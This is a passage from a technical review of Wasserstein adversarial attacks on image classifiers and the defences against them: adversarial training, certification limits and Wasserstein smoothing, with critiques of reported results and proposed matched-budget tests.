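Subramanyam's comparison table also has rows labelled "Wong et al." and "Hu et al.", with MNIST accuracies of 0.0% and 4.66%, apparently for the two balanced attacks on the undefended network. These rows were almost certainly copied from the earlier table, because they are identical to the accuracies of the two defended networks under the unbalanced attack, and a coincidence at 4.66% is very unlikely. (Taken literally, they would mean that the attack of Wong and colleagues is stronger than the unbalanced one.) The preprint therefore contains no accuracy for any balanced Wasserstein attack on the undefended networks, so it gives no evidence that relaxing the marginals makes an attack stronger.

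Subramanyam warns that his distance cannot be compared with those of Wong and colleagues or Hu and colleagues, because his transport is unbalanced. His measurements on rotated and translated images support the warning. He used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, scales and rotates one set of points to fit another, and also reported Wasserstein distances. His distances use a global cost matrix, while those of the other two groups use local ones.

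| Change to MNIST digits | Global (Subramanyam) | Local (Wong and colleagues) | Local (Hu and colleagues) | Global ÷ Wong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 4.0 |
| Rotation, 20° | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 1.3 |
| Rotation, 30° | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0.118 | 1.1 |
| Translation, 5% | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.059 | 1.6 |
| Translation, 15% | 0.360 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 4.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 0.497 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.1 |

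The distances differ in more than their units, since the last column isn't constant. It ranges from 1.1 to 4.0, and from 1.1 to 2.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Rotating a digit by 30° is a bigger change than translating it by 15% under both local measures, but under the global measure the translation is two and a half times as big as the rotation. A radius of 0.1 in the units of Wong and colleagues would allow the average 15% translation but not the average 30° rotation. No radius in Subramanyam's units does that, so rescaling ε can't make the budgets equal.

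The local figures may not be exact distances. A 15% translation moves an MNIST digit 4.2 pixels, but a 5 by 5 window lets mass move only two pixels in each direction, and the 7 by 7 window that Subramanyam and Raj use allows three. If the figures compare the original digit with the translated one, no transport plan within either window could complete the move, so the figures would have to come from a larger window or from a calculation that leaves some mass unmatched.

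### Sensitivity and appearance

Subramanyam tested the attack's sensitivity to three settings by varying each one on a single example image while keeping the other two at their usual values.

| Setting | Usual value | Other values tried | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal penalty, τ | 0.01 | 0.1, 1 | No significant change |
| Entropic regularisation, η | 0.001 | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.005, 0.01 | Severe distortion at 0.01, closer to the original at small values |
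| Weight on staying close to w, γ | 0.5 | 0.005, 0.05, 5, 50 | Blurred and darker at 0.005, imperceptible distortion at high values |

He concludes that the attack is "not highly sensitive" to these settings. This is reasonable for τ, but a tenfold increase in η ruined the image. The test also covers only appearance and gives no accuracies, so it doesn't show whether the settings that produce clean-looking images also produce strong attacks.

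At γ = 50, the transport terms have almost no influence on the image, and the projection returns nearly what the gradient step produced. The image still looked fine, so small gradient steps are a more likely explanation for its quality than the transport terms.

Subramanyam also compared how successful attacks looked on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In his judgement, Hu and colleagues' attack left more artefacts, Wong and colleagues' attack reduced the brightness, and his own images were closest to the originals. The loss of brightness is plausible, because Wong and colleagues' clamping discards mass. But he compared only a handful of images, without a panel of viewers, and he doesn't give the radii for the two balanced attacks. An attack with a larger radius tends to look worse even if it is better designed.

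He does calculate distances for one illustration, in which an image and a slightly rotated copy have an L-infinity distance of 1 but a Wasserstein distance of only 0.0015. He gives this as a reason to prefer Wasserstein budgets. Reporting both distances for his attacked images would have removed much of the uncertainty about how large the perturbations were.

### Later work

No independent group seems to have re-evaluated the unbalanced attack up to 2026, although a small test inside a paper on another subject would be easy to miss. Chaudhuri's thesis claims "significantly stronger attacks with better image quality" for the same kind of threat model, but it comes from the same group as the attack. Subramanyam and Raj evaluate their defence only against L2 and L-infinity attacks and AutoAttack.

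Although Bertolace and colleagues cite the attack of Wong and colleagues but not the unbalanced one, their experiments show a simple way to compare attacks with different budgets. They plotted accuracy against the average total change in pixel values for both their transport-based attack and the fast gradient sign method, which has an L-infinity budget. On linear classifiers that separate two MNIST digits (0 from 1, or 3 from 8), their attack gave lower accuracy for the same total change, mainly when the change was small. Measuring the finished images avoids the problem of incompatible radii, but total change isn't enough for testing a Wasserstein attack because it ignores how far brightness moves.

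### A matched-budget test

A fair test would run every attack on the same networks and test images, clip the results to the valid brightness range, and then measure each attacked image z against its original x in four ways:

- **Mass created or destroyed, U:** the difference between the total brightness of z and that of x.
- **Transport cost, T:** the lowest cost of moving as much mass as the two images have in common, which is the smaller of their totals.
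- **L-infinity norm** of z − x.
- **L2 norm** of z − x.

Dividing U and T by the total brightness of x makes them comparable across images. For a balanced attack, U is zero and T is the usual Wasserstein distance. T must be computed with an exact solver and the same global cost matrix for every attack, as in the checks that Wu and colleagues ran with a linear-programming solver. An attack's own regularised plan could overstate the cost or, in the unbalanced case, omit most of the change.

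Together, U and T measure changes that the unbalanced attack's stopping rule misses. Swapping the two pixels of x = (0.9, 0.1) passes that rule with a transport cost of zero, but gives T = 0.8 and U = 0. Dimming both pixels by half gives T = 0 and U = 0.5.

T arguably overstates the size of an unbalanced attack's perturbation. If an attack darkens one corner of an image and brightens another, T counts mass as moving between the corners, even though the attack destroyed it in one and created it in the other. Repeating the measurement with a fixed penalty λ for each unit of mass created or destroyed, as in partial transport, would address this. Results for several values of λ would show whether the ranking of the attacks depends on the penalty.

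The unbalanced attack has no enforced radius, so the tester would have to vary its step size and number of steps and keep every image that fools the network. The attack would count as successful on an image at a given budget only if it found a misclassified version with both T and U within that budget. The natural comparisons are the dual projection attack of Wu and colleagues at equal T, and L-infinity PGD with small steps at equal L-infinity norm. If the unbalanced attack beats dual projection only when U is well above zero, its advantage comes from the freedom to change brightness. All the attacks should also use the same number of gradient computations and well-tuned steps, since the choice of step strongly affected the attack of Hu and colleagues.

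Running the attack without the projection, as ten plain gradient steps of 0.02, would take the least compute and perhaps be the most revealing test. If neighbouring pixels are one unit apart, the projection undoes very little of each step except in dark areas, so accuracy on photographs might hardly change. The CIFAR-10 result would then be due to the gradient steps and not to unbalanced transport.

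## Defences against Wasserstein attacks

The main defence against Wasserstein attacks is adversarial training, and its measured benefit depends heavily on the attack used to test the trained network. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images from their own attack. To save time, they used only 50 PGD steps per image, let the radius grow within a range, and trained on the first image that fooled the network. Under their attack at ε = 0.1, the trained network had 76% accuracy and the undefended one had 3%. Training lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.7% to 80.7%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network was the only one of four that their attack could not reduce to zero accuracy.

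### Stronger attacks on the same networks

Hu and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 network and reduced its accuracy to 20% at a reported radius of 100, or about 0.098 after dividing by the pixel count. Because they sum over the three colour channels, this is about 0.033 on the whole-image scale if the channels contribute equally. The stronger attack therefore reduced accuracy far more with about a third of the radius.

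The following table gives every radius on the whole-image scale. For the attack of Hu and colleagues, this means dividing the reported radius by 784 for MNIST and by 3 × 1,024 for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Network trained by | Attack | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wong and colleagues | Original attack | 0.5 | 86.5% |
| MNIST | Wong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | 0.13 | 39% |
| MNIST | Wong and colleagues | Dual projection | 0.1 | 1.1% |
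| MNIST | Hu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | 0.13 | 81% |
| MNIST | Hu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | 0.51 | 41% |
| MNIST | Wu and colleagues | Dual projection | 0.5 | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wong and colleagues | Original attack | 0.1 | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | 0.033 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wong and colleagues | Frank-Wolfe | 0.005 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | 0.033 | 52% |
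| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | Dual projection | 0.005 | 56.8% |

On MNIST, training on the original attack made the network more vulnerable to dual projection. Under dual projection at ε = 0.1, the trained network had 1.1% accuracy and the undefended one had 63.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained network had overfitted to the original attack, which is consistent with its 86.5% accuracy under that attack at five times the radius.

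Training did help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at ε = 0.005 was 41.2% for the trained network and 3.4% for the undefended one. The training radii may explain why the two datasets differ. On CIFAR-10 they ran from 0.01 to 0.38, and the smallest was twice the largest test radius. On MNIST they ran from 0.1 to 2.1, which overlaps the test radii, and the original attack used only about a fifth of its budget.

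The table also suggests that dual projection is stronger than the attack of Hu and colleagues on trained networks, although the two seemed about equal on an undefended MNIST network. Against the network that Wong and colleagues trained on MNIST, dual projection did much more damage with a slightly smaller budget. (The 39% may be slightly too high as a share of all test images, because the same series of results starts at 100%, above the network's clean accuracy of 97%.)

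### The retrained networks

Hu and colleagues retrained both networks on their stronger attack. Clean accuracy was 92.8% on MNIST and 84.4% on CIFAR-10. Under the original attack at large radii, their networks did worse than those of Wong and colleagues, and adding capacity did not close the gap. Hu and colleagues suspect that Wong and colleagues' networks had overfitted to the weaker attack.

Their CIFAR-10 accuracy falls from 52% at a reported radius of 100 to 43% at 200, then stays at exactly 43% at 400, 800 and 1,600. A radius of 1,600 is about 0.52 on the whole-image scale, which allows a total change of about 1,500 over 3,072 pixel values, or nearly half the brightness range per value on average. A working attack should fool more images when the radius grows eightfold, so the constant accuracy suggests the attack may be failing against their network, although it reduced the accuracy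 of Wong and colleagues' network to zero.

Blurring gives a rough check on that plateau. Gaussian blur with a width of 5 pixels has an average distance of about 0.53 on the same scale, and it left the retrained network with 35.1% accuracy. A fixed blur that doesn't depend on the network lowered accuracy more than the attack did at about the same distance. Some of the blurred images must exceed the budget, so this isn't proof, but the true adversarial accuracy at that radius is probably well below 43%.

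Wu and colleagues used their Frank-Wolfe attack for adversarial training because it is fast. Their MNIST network, trained at a fixed radius of 0.3, had a clean accuracy of 95.8%. Dual projection reduced its accuracy to 80.2% at that radius and 59.7% at 0.5. Training collapsed at radii of 0.4 and 0.5. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at a radius of 0.005, had a clean accuracy of 82.6% and an accuracy of 56.8% under dual projection at the same radius.

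They describe both figures as accuracy against three attacks, but each equals the accuracy under dual projection alone, the strongest of the three. Accuracy against all three together could be lower, because an image should count as a failure if any one of the attacks fools the network.

The late correction of pixel values adds more doubt. Without it, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5 was 44.6% instead of 59.7%, and an attack that kept pixels within the brightness limit throughout might give a figure between the two. The correction clearly weakens the Frank-Wolfe attack on the older MNIST network, where accuracy rises from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5.

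Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with different attacks, and dual projection, which Wu and colleagues used, seems to be the harder test. This may partly explain why the network of Hu and colleagues looks far more robust, keeping 52% accuracy at more than six times the radius.

### Networks trained on the unbalanced attack

Subramanyam also used his unbalanced attack for training. He raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 because, he argued, the changes to training images need not be imperceptible. Under AutoAttack, the trained MNIST network had 85.65% accuracy and the undefended one had 0.00%. But on Fashion-MNIST, the trained network had 10.0% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

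The AutoAttack result shows some resistance to norm-bounded changes, but unbalanced transport may contribute little to it. Twenty sign steps of 0.02 can change a pixel by up to 0.4, and if neighbouring pixels are one unit apart, the projection undoes very little of this change in bright areas. Training would then resemble ordinary L-infinity adversarial training on the strokes of each digit. The natural control would be a network trained on the same gradient steps without the projection.

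The accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack equals chance and may be the result of a numerical failure. Even if it is genuine, the size of the changes to the images matters more than the accuracy, because the attack has no fixed radius. A defence that forced the attacker to make much larger changes would partly succeed even if accuracy eventually fell to zero.

Before calling any of these networks robust, a tester would need adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. For Wasserstein-trained networks, a reasonable set of tests would be:

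- Run dual projection and the capped Sinkhorn attack at equal measured transport cost, with many steps and several random starts.
- Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy stops falling first, as it did on CIFAR-10, the attack needs repair.
- Try images that fool other networks, and searches that don't use gradients. If these beat the gradient attacks, the network probably has misleading gradients that hide harmful images nearby.
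- Change the total brightness as well as moving it, since dimming alone broke an earlier defence.
- Count an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it.

### Transfer from L-infinity training

A network can gain some resistance to Wasserstein attacks without being trained on them. Wong and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network from earlier work that had been trained for provable robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 2/255. At ε = 0.1, the network kept 61% accuracy, about five points below its clean accuracy of 66.3%. The standard network lost more than 90 points at the same radius.

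The comparison is weakened because the L-infinity network was a smaller design than the standard ResNet-18 and already mislabelled 33.7% of clean images, which left the attack fewer correct predictions to change. At ε = 0.1, the Wasserstein-trained network was still 15 percentage points more accurate than the L-infinity network.

The 61% also comes from the original attack, whose images may suit an L-infinity defence unusually well. In the CIFAR-10 examples that Wong and colleagues show for the standard network, no pixel changed by more than 0.165 summed over its three channels, which is 0.055 per channel if spread evenly, or about 14 brightness steps. The more accurate attacks concentrate their budget on a few pixels and can change each by most of the brightness range. L-infinity training gives no obvious protection against such large changes, so it could be much less effective against attacks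 that use dual projection.

On MNIST, attacks needed a substantially larger Wasserstein radius to succeed as often against a network with provable L-infinity robustness up to 0.1 as against the standard network. The robust network's accuracy still fell to zero as the radius grew.

### Translation, rotation and blur

If Wasserstein budgets capture natural changes such as small translations, rotations and blurs, training against Wasserstein attacks should also protect a network from those changes. Hu and colleagues tested this by transforming the test images and comparing their retrained networks with standard ones.

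| Change | MNIST, standard | MNIST, trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Translation, 5% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation, 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation, 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation, 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation, 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
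| Rotation, 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, width 3 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, width 5 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, width 7 | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Training lowered accuracy in eight of the nine MNIST tests and raised it by one point in the other. Hu and colleagues say the defence worked only against blur on CIFAR-10. The 6.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20° arguably also counts as a success, especially since the trained network was 10 points less accurate than the standard one on unaltered images. For smaller rotations, the trained network lost fewer points than the standard one but was still less accurate.

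The defence had little room to improve accuracy on translated CIFAR-10 images. The standard network lost only 1.2 points when images moved by a fifth of their width, probably because ordinary training on CIFAR-10 uses randomly cropped images. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who knows which transformations to expect can train on them directly.

The solver may partly explain the blur result. Strong entropic regularisation spreads each pixel's mass over its neighbours, roughly as a blur does, so the network may have been trained on blurred images. An L-infinity-trained network would be a useful comparison, since any defence that makes a network less dependent on fine detail might help with blur.

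Hu and colleagues attribute the disappointing results partly to the small radius that current training can defend, and expect that defending a larger one would help. It might, but a naturally transformed image is only one image in a Wasserstein ball that also contains far more harmful ones. Training against the most harmful ones lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, which is more than the standard networks lost in most of the milder tests.

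### Why interval bounds fail

A certificate gives a radius within which no attack can change the network's prediction, so unlike adversarial accuracy, it does not depend on the strength of any particular attack.

Many certification methods start from a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and compute the possible range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the ranges of the final scores show that the true label always scores highest, the method certifies the image. These methods suit L-infinity balls because such a ball is exactly a set of separate intervals, one for each pixel.

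Separate intervals for each pixel value cannot describe a Wasserstein ball, because all the pixels share one budget. In a flat grey CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.47, a budget of ε = 0.005 allows 7.2 units of brightness to move by one pixel. Lowering any one value to 0 takes 0.47 units, and raising it to 1 takes 0.53, so each value's interval is the whole range from 0 to 1. Together the intervals allow every possible image, including ones of other classes, and a method that relies on them cannot certify anything. The real budget allows only about 13 such changes at once.

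A tiny budget still gives narrow intervals, so Wong and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the intervals as immediately vacuous. For the grey image, intervals as narrow as the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 correspond to ε of about 0.00002, or 1/250 of 0.005.

The first layer could do better by using the transport budget directly. Suppose a unit adds up pixel values with weights w. Moving one unit of brightness from pixel a to pixel b changes the sum by w_b − w_a and uses C(a,b) of the budget. The sum can therefore change by at most

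(transport budget) × the largest value of |w_b − w_a| / C(a,b).

For a 5 by 5 filter over three channels with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, a budget of 7.2 changes the sum by at most 1.44, whereas the separate intervals allow a change of up to about 4. But the bounds for the next layer would again let the units vary independently, without the shared budget, so this improvement alone may not give a deep network useful certificates.

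### Wasserstein smoothing

In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) presented what they believed to be the first certified defence against Wasserstein attacks. It builds on randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large margin, a small change to the image cannot change the result.

The new idea is to add the noise to flows between neighbouring pixels. Each pair of side-by-side pixels has one flow, which is positive if mass moves right or down and negative if it moves left or up. A 28 by 28 image has 1,512 such flows. Write δ for the list of flows that turns image x into image z. Its L1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the total mass crossing the borders between pixels. A mass that travels three pixels crosses three borders, so the L1 norm counts distance as well as amount. Under city-block ground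 distance,

W(x, z) = the smallest ‖δ‖₁ of any flows that turn x into z.

Suppose 0.1 of the mass in the row x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) moves from the first pixel to the third. The flow between each pair of neighbouring pixels is 0.1, so ‖δ‖₁ = 0.2. This equals the Wasserstein distance, because 0.1 of the mass moves two pixels. The flows in a row are unique, but on a grid mass can also circulate around a loop of pixels. This adds to the L1 norm without changing the image, so the formula needs the minimum over all flows that produce the same image.

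The certificate then works like an existing certificate for L1 changes, with flows in place of pixels. The classifier adds independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow. In the example, noise of 0.02 on the first flow and −0.01 on the second turns x into (0.48, 0.33, 0.19). The pixels still sum to 1, although larger noise can make individual pixels negative.

Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets label i. The theorem of Levine and Feizi is that if

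pᵢ(x) ≥ exp(2√2·ρ/σ) · pⱼ(x) for every other label j,

then label i still has at least as high a probability as any other label for every image z with W(x, z) ≤ ρ.

The proof uses the density of Laplace noise, which is proportional to exp(−√2|t|/σ). Shifting the flows by a total of ρ therefore changes the density of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(√2·ρ/σ). The leading label's probability can fall by at most this factor, and any other label's can rise by at most the same factor. To guarantee that the leading label stays ahead, the theorem requires its original probability to exceed every other label's by the square of this factor, which is the exponential term exp(2√2·ρ/σ).

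Most attacks use Euclidean ground distance, under which a ball of the same radius is larger, so Levine and Feizi divide the radius by √2. They also replace the best rival's probability with 1 − p, where p is a lower bound on the leader's probability. This gives a simple formula:

certified radius = (σ/4) · log(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0115 when transport cost is measured by Euclidean distance, so moving up to 1.15% of the mass by one pixel cannot change the label.

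The classifier has to estimate p from samples. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 noisy copies of each image to pick the leading label and another 10,000 to bound its probability with 95% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is only about 0.9997, which limits the radius to about 0.020 at σ = 0.01. Doubling that limit through sampling alone would take over 30 million copies per image.

### Certified radii

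The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half the test images have a certificate for the correct label. Levine and Feizi report it for several noise levels.

| Data | Noise, σ | Accuracy of smoothed classifier | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.22% | 0 |
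| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.01% | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.39% | 0.000179 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.57% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 68.75% | 0.000209 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 61.65% | 0.000127 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same winning margin but makes the noisy copies harder to classify, so each dataset has an intermediate noise level that works best.

The best radii are small. In a digit with a total brightness of 100, a radius of 0.0132 covers moving 1.3 fully white pixels by one pixel. In a CIFAR-10 image with a total brightness of 1,444, a radius of 0.000223 covers moving about a third of one fully white value by one pixel. Wu and colleagues tested their trained network at a radius of 0.005, which is about 22 times larger.

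Flow noise beats the simpler method of adding Laplace noise to every pixel and converting the resulting L1 certificate. On MNIST, the best median radius for the simpler method was 0.0062, less than half the 0.0132 for flow noise. The conversion accounts for only a factor of √2 of this gap. Levine and Feizi attribute the rest to how the noise adds up. In a k by k patch, pixel noise gives the total brightness a variance of k²σ², while flow noise gives it only 4kσ², because flows inside the patch cancel. By these formulas, flow noise is worse for patches narrower than 4 pixels and better only for wider ones.

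They also ran the original attack on their smoothed classifiers. On MNIST, smoothing was more effective than adversarial training against small perturbations but less effective against large ones. On CIFAR-10, it was much better than no defence but weaker than adversarial training. To be fair to the attacker, they estimated each gradient from 128 noisy copies and counted every abstention as a mistake.

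On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The true median robust radius lies somewhere between the two. Later attacks fooled undefended and adversarially trained networks at much smaller radii than the original attack did, so they would probably narrow the gap by lowering the upper figure. They could not succeed within the certified radius, apart from the small chance that sampling error made the certificate wrong.

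### Attacks that create or destroy mass

The certificate does not cover unbalanced attacks in general. The theorem compares two images with the same total mass, and flows cannot change that total. If a classifier works on raw brightness, even a slight uniform dimming is outside the guarantee.

Dividing every input by its total brightness before classification removes the effect of dimming, because a dimmed image becomes identical to the original. But it turns other changes in mass into transport, often a large amount. Suppose an attacker adds one white pixel, of brightness 1, to a digit with a total brightness of 100, at an average distance of 15 pixels from the digit's brightness. After normalisation, the new pixel holds 1/101 of the mass, and the Wasserstein distance from the original is 15/101, or about 0.15. That is 11 times the best median certified radius on MNIST. A certificate with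 that radius would cover an added pixel in the same place only up to a brightness of about 0.09.

For colour images, the certificate makes the stronger assumption that red, green and blue each keep their own total brightness, so it doesn't cover a tint that moves brightness from blue to red. Normalising each channel separately would extend the guarantee to such tints, but it would also discard colour information that the classifier may need.

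The method could in principle extend to created and destroyed mass. The classifier would work on raw brightness and add Laplace noise of standard deviation σ/λ to each pixel and σ to each flow. By the same density argument, the certificate would limit the transport cost plus λ for each unit of mass created or destroyed. This per-unit penalty is the one used in partial transport, so the guarantee would not carry over directly to the Kullback-Leibler penalty in Subramanyam's attack. The extension would also bring back some of the pixel noise that made the simpler method weaker. A large λ keeps that noise small but reduces the amount of created mass that the certificate covers.

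### Time series

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, adapted Wasserstein smoothing to heartbeat recordings. The method should suit a single series well, because mass can move only forwards or backwards in time, and the noise changes the total over any stretch, however long, only by moving mass across its two ends. However, Wang and colleagues report only some gain in accuracy against their own Wasserstein attack and limitations in many cases, and they call for stronger certificates.

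Two features of the setting may have made the defence harder. Some of the datasets are very small, one with only 23 training examples, so there is little data for learning to classify noisy signals. The attack may also change a signal's total. Wang and colleagues compute the distance by adding up the gaps between the two signals' running totals, which gives a finite answer even when the final totals differ. In a series of 96 steps, adding one unit at the last step gives a distance of 1, while adding it at the first gives 96. Unless the attack rescales the signals to equal totals, it can therefore add mass near the end of a recording with little increase in distance, and a certificate based on flows offers no protection against this.
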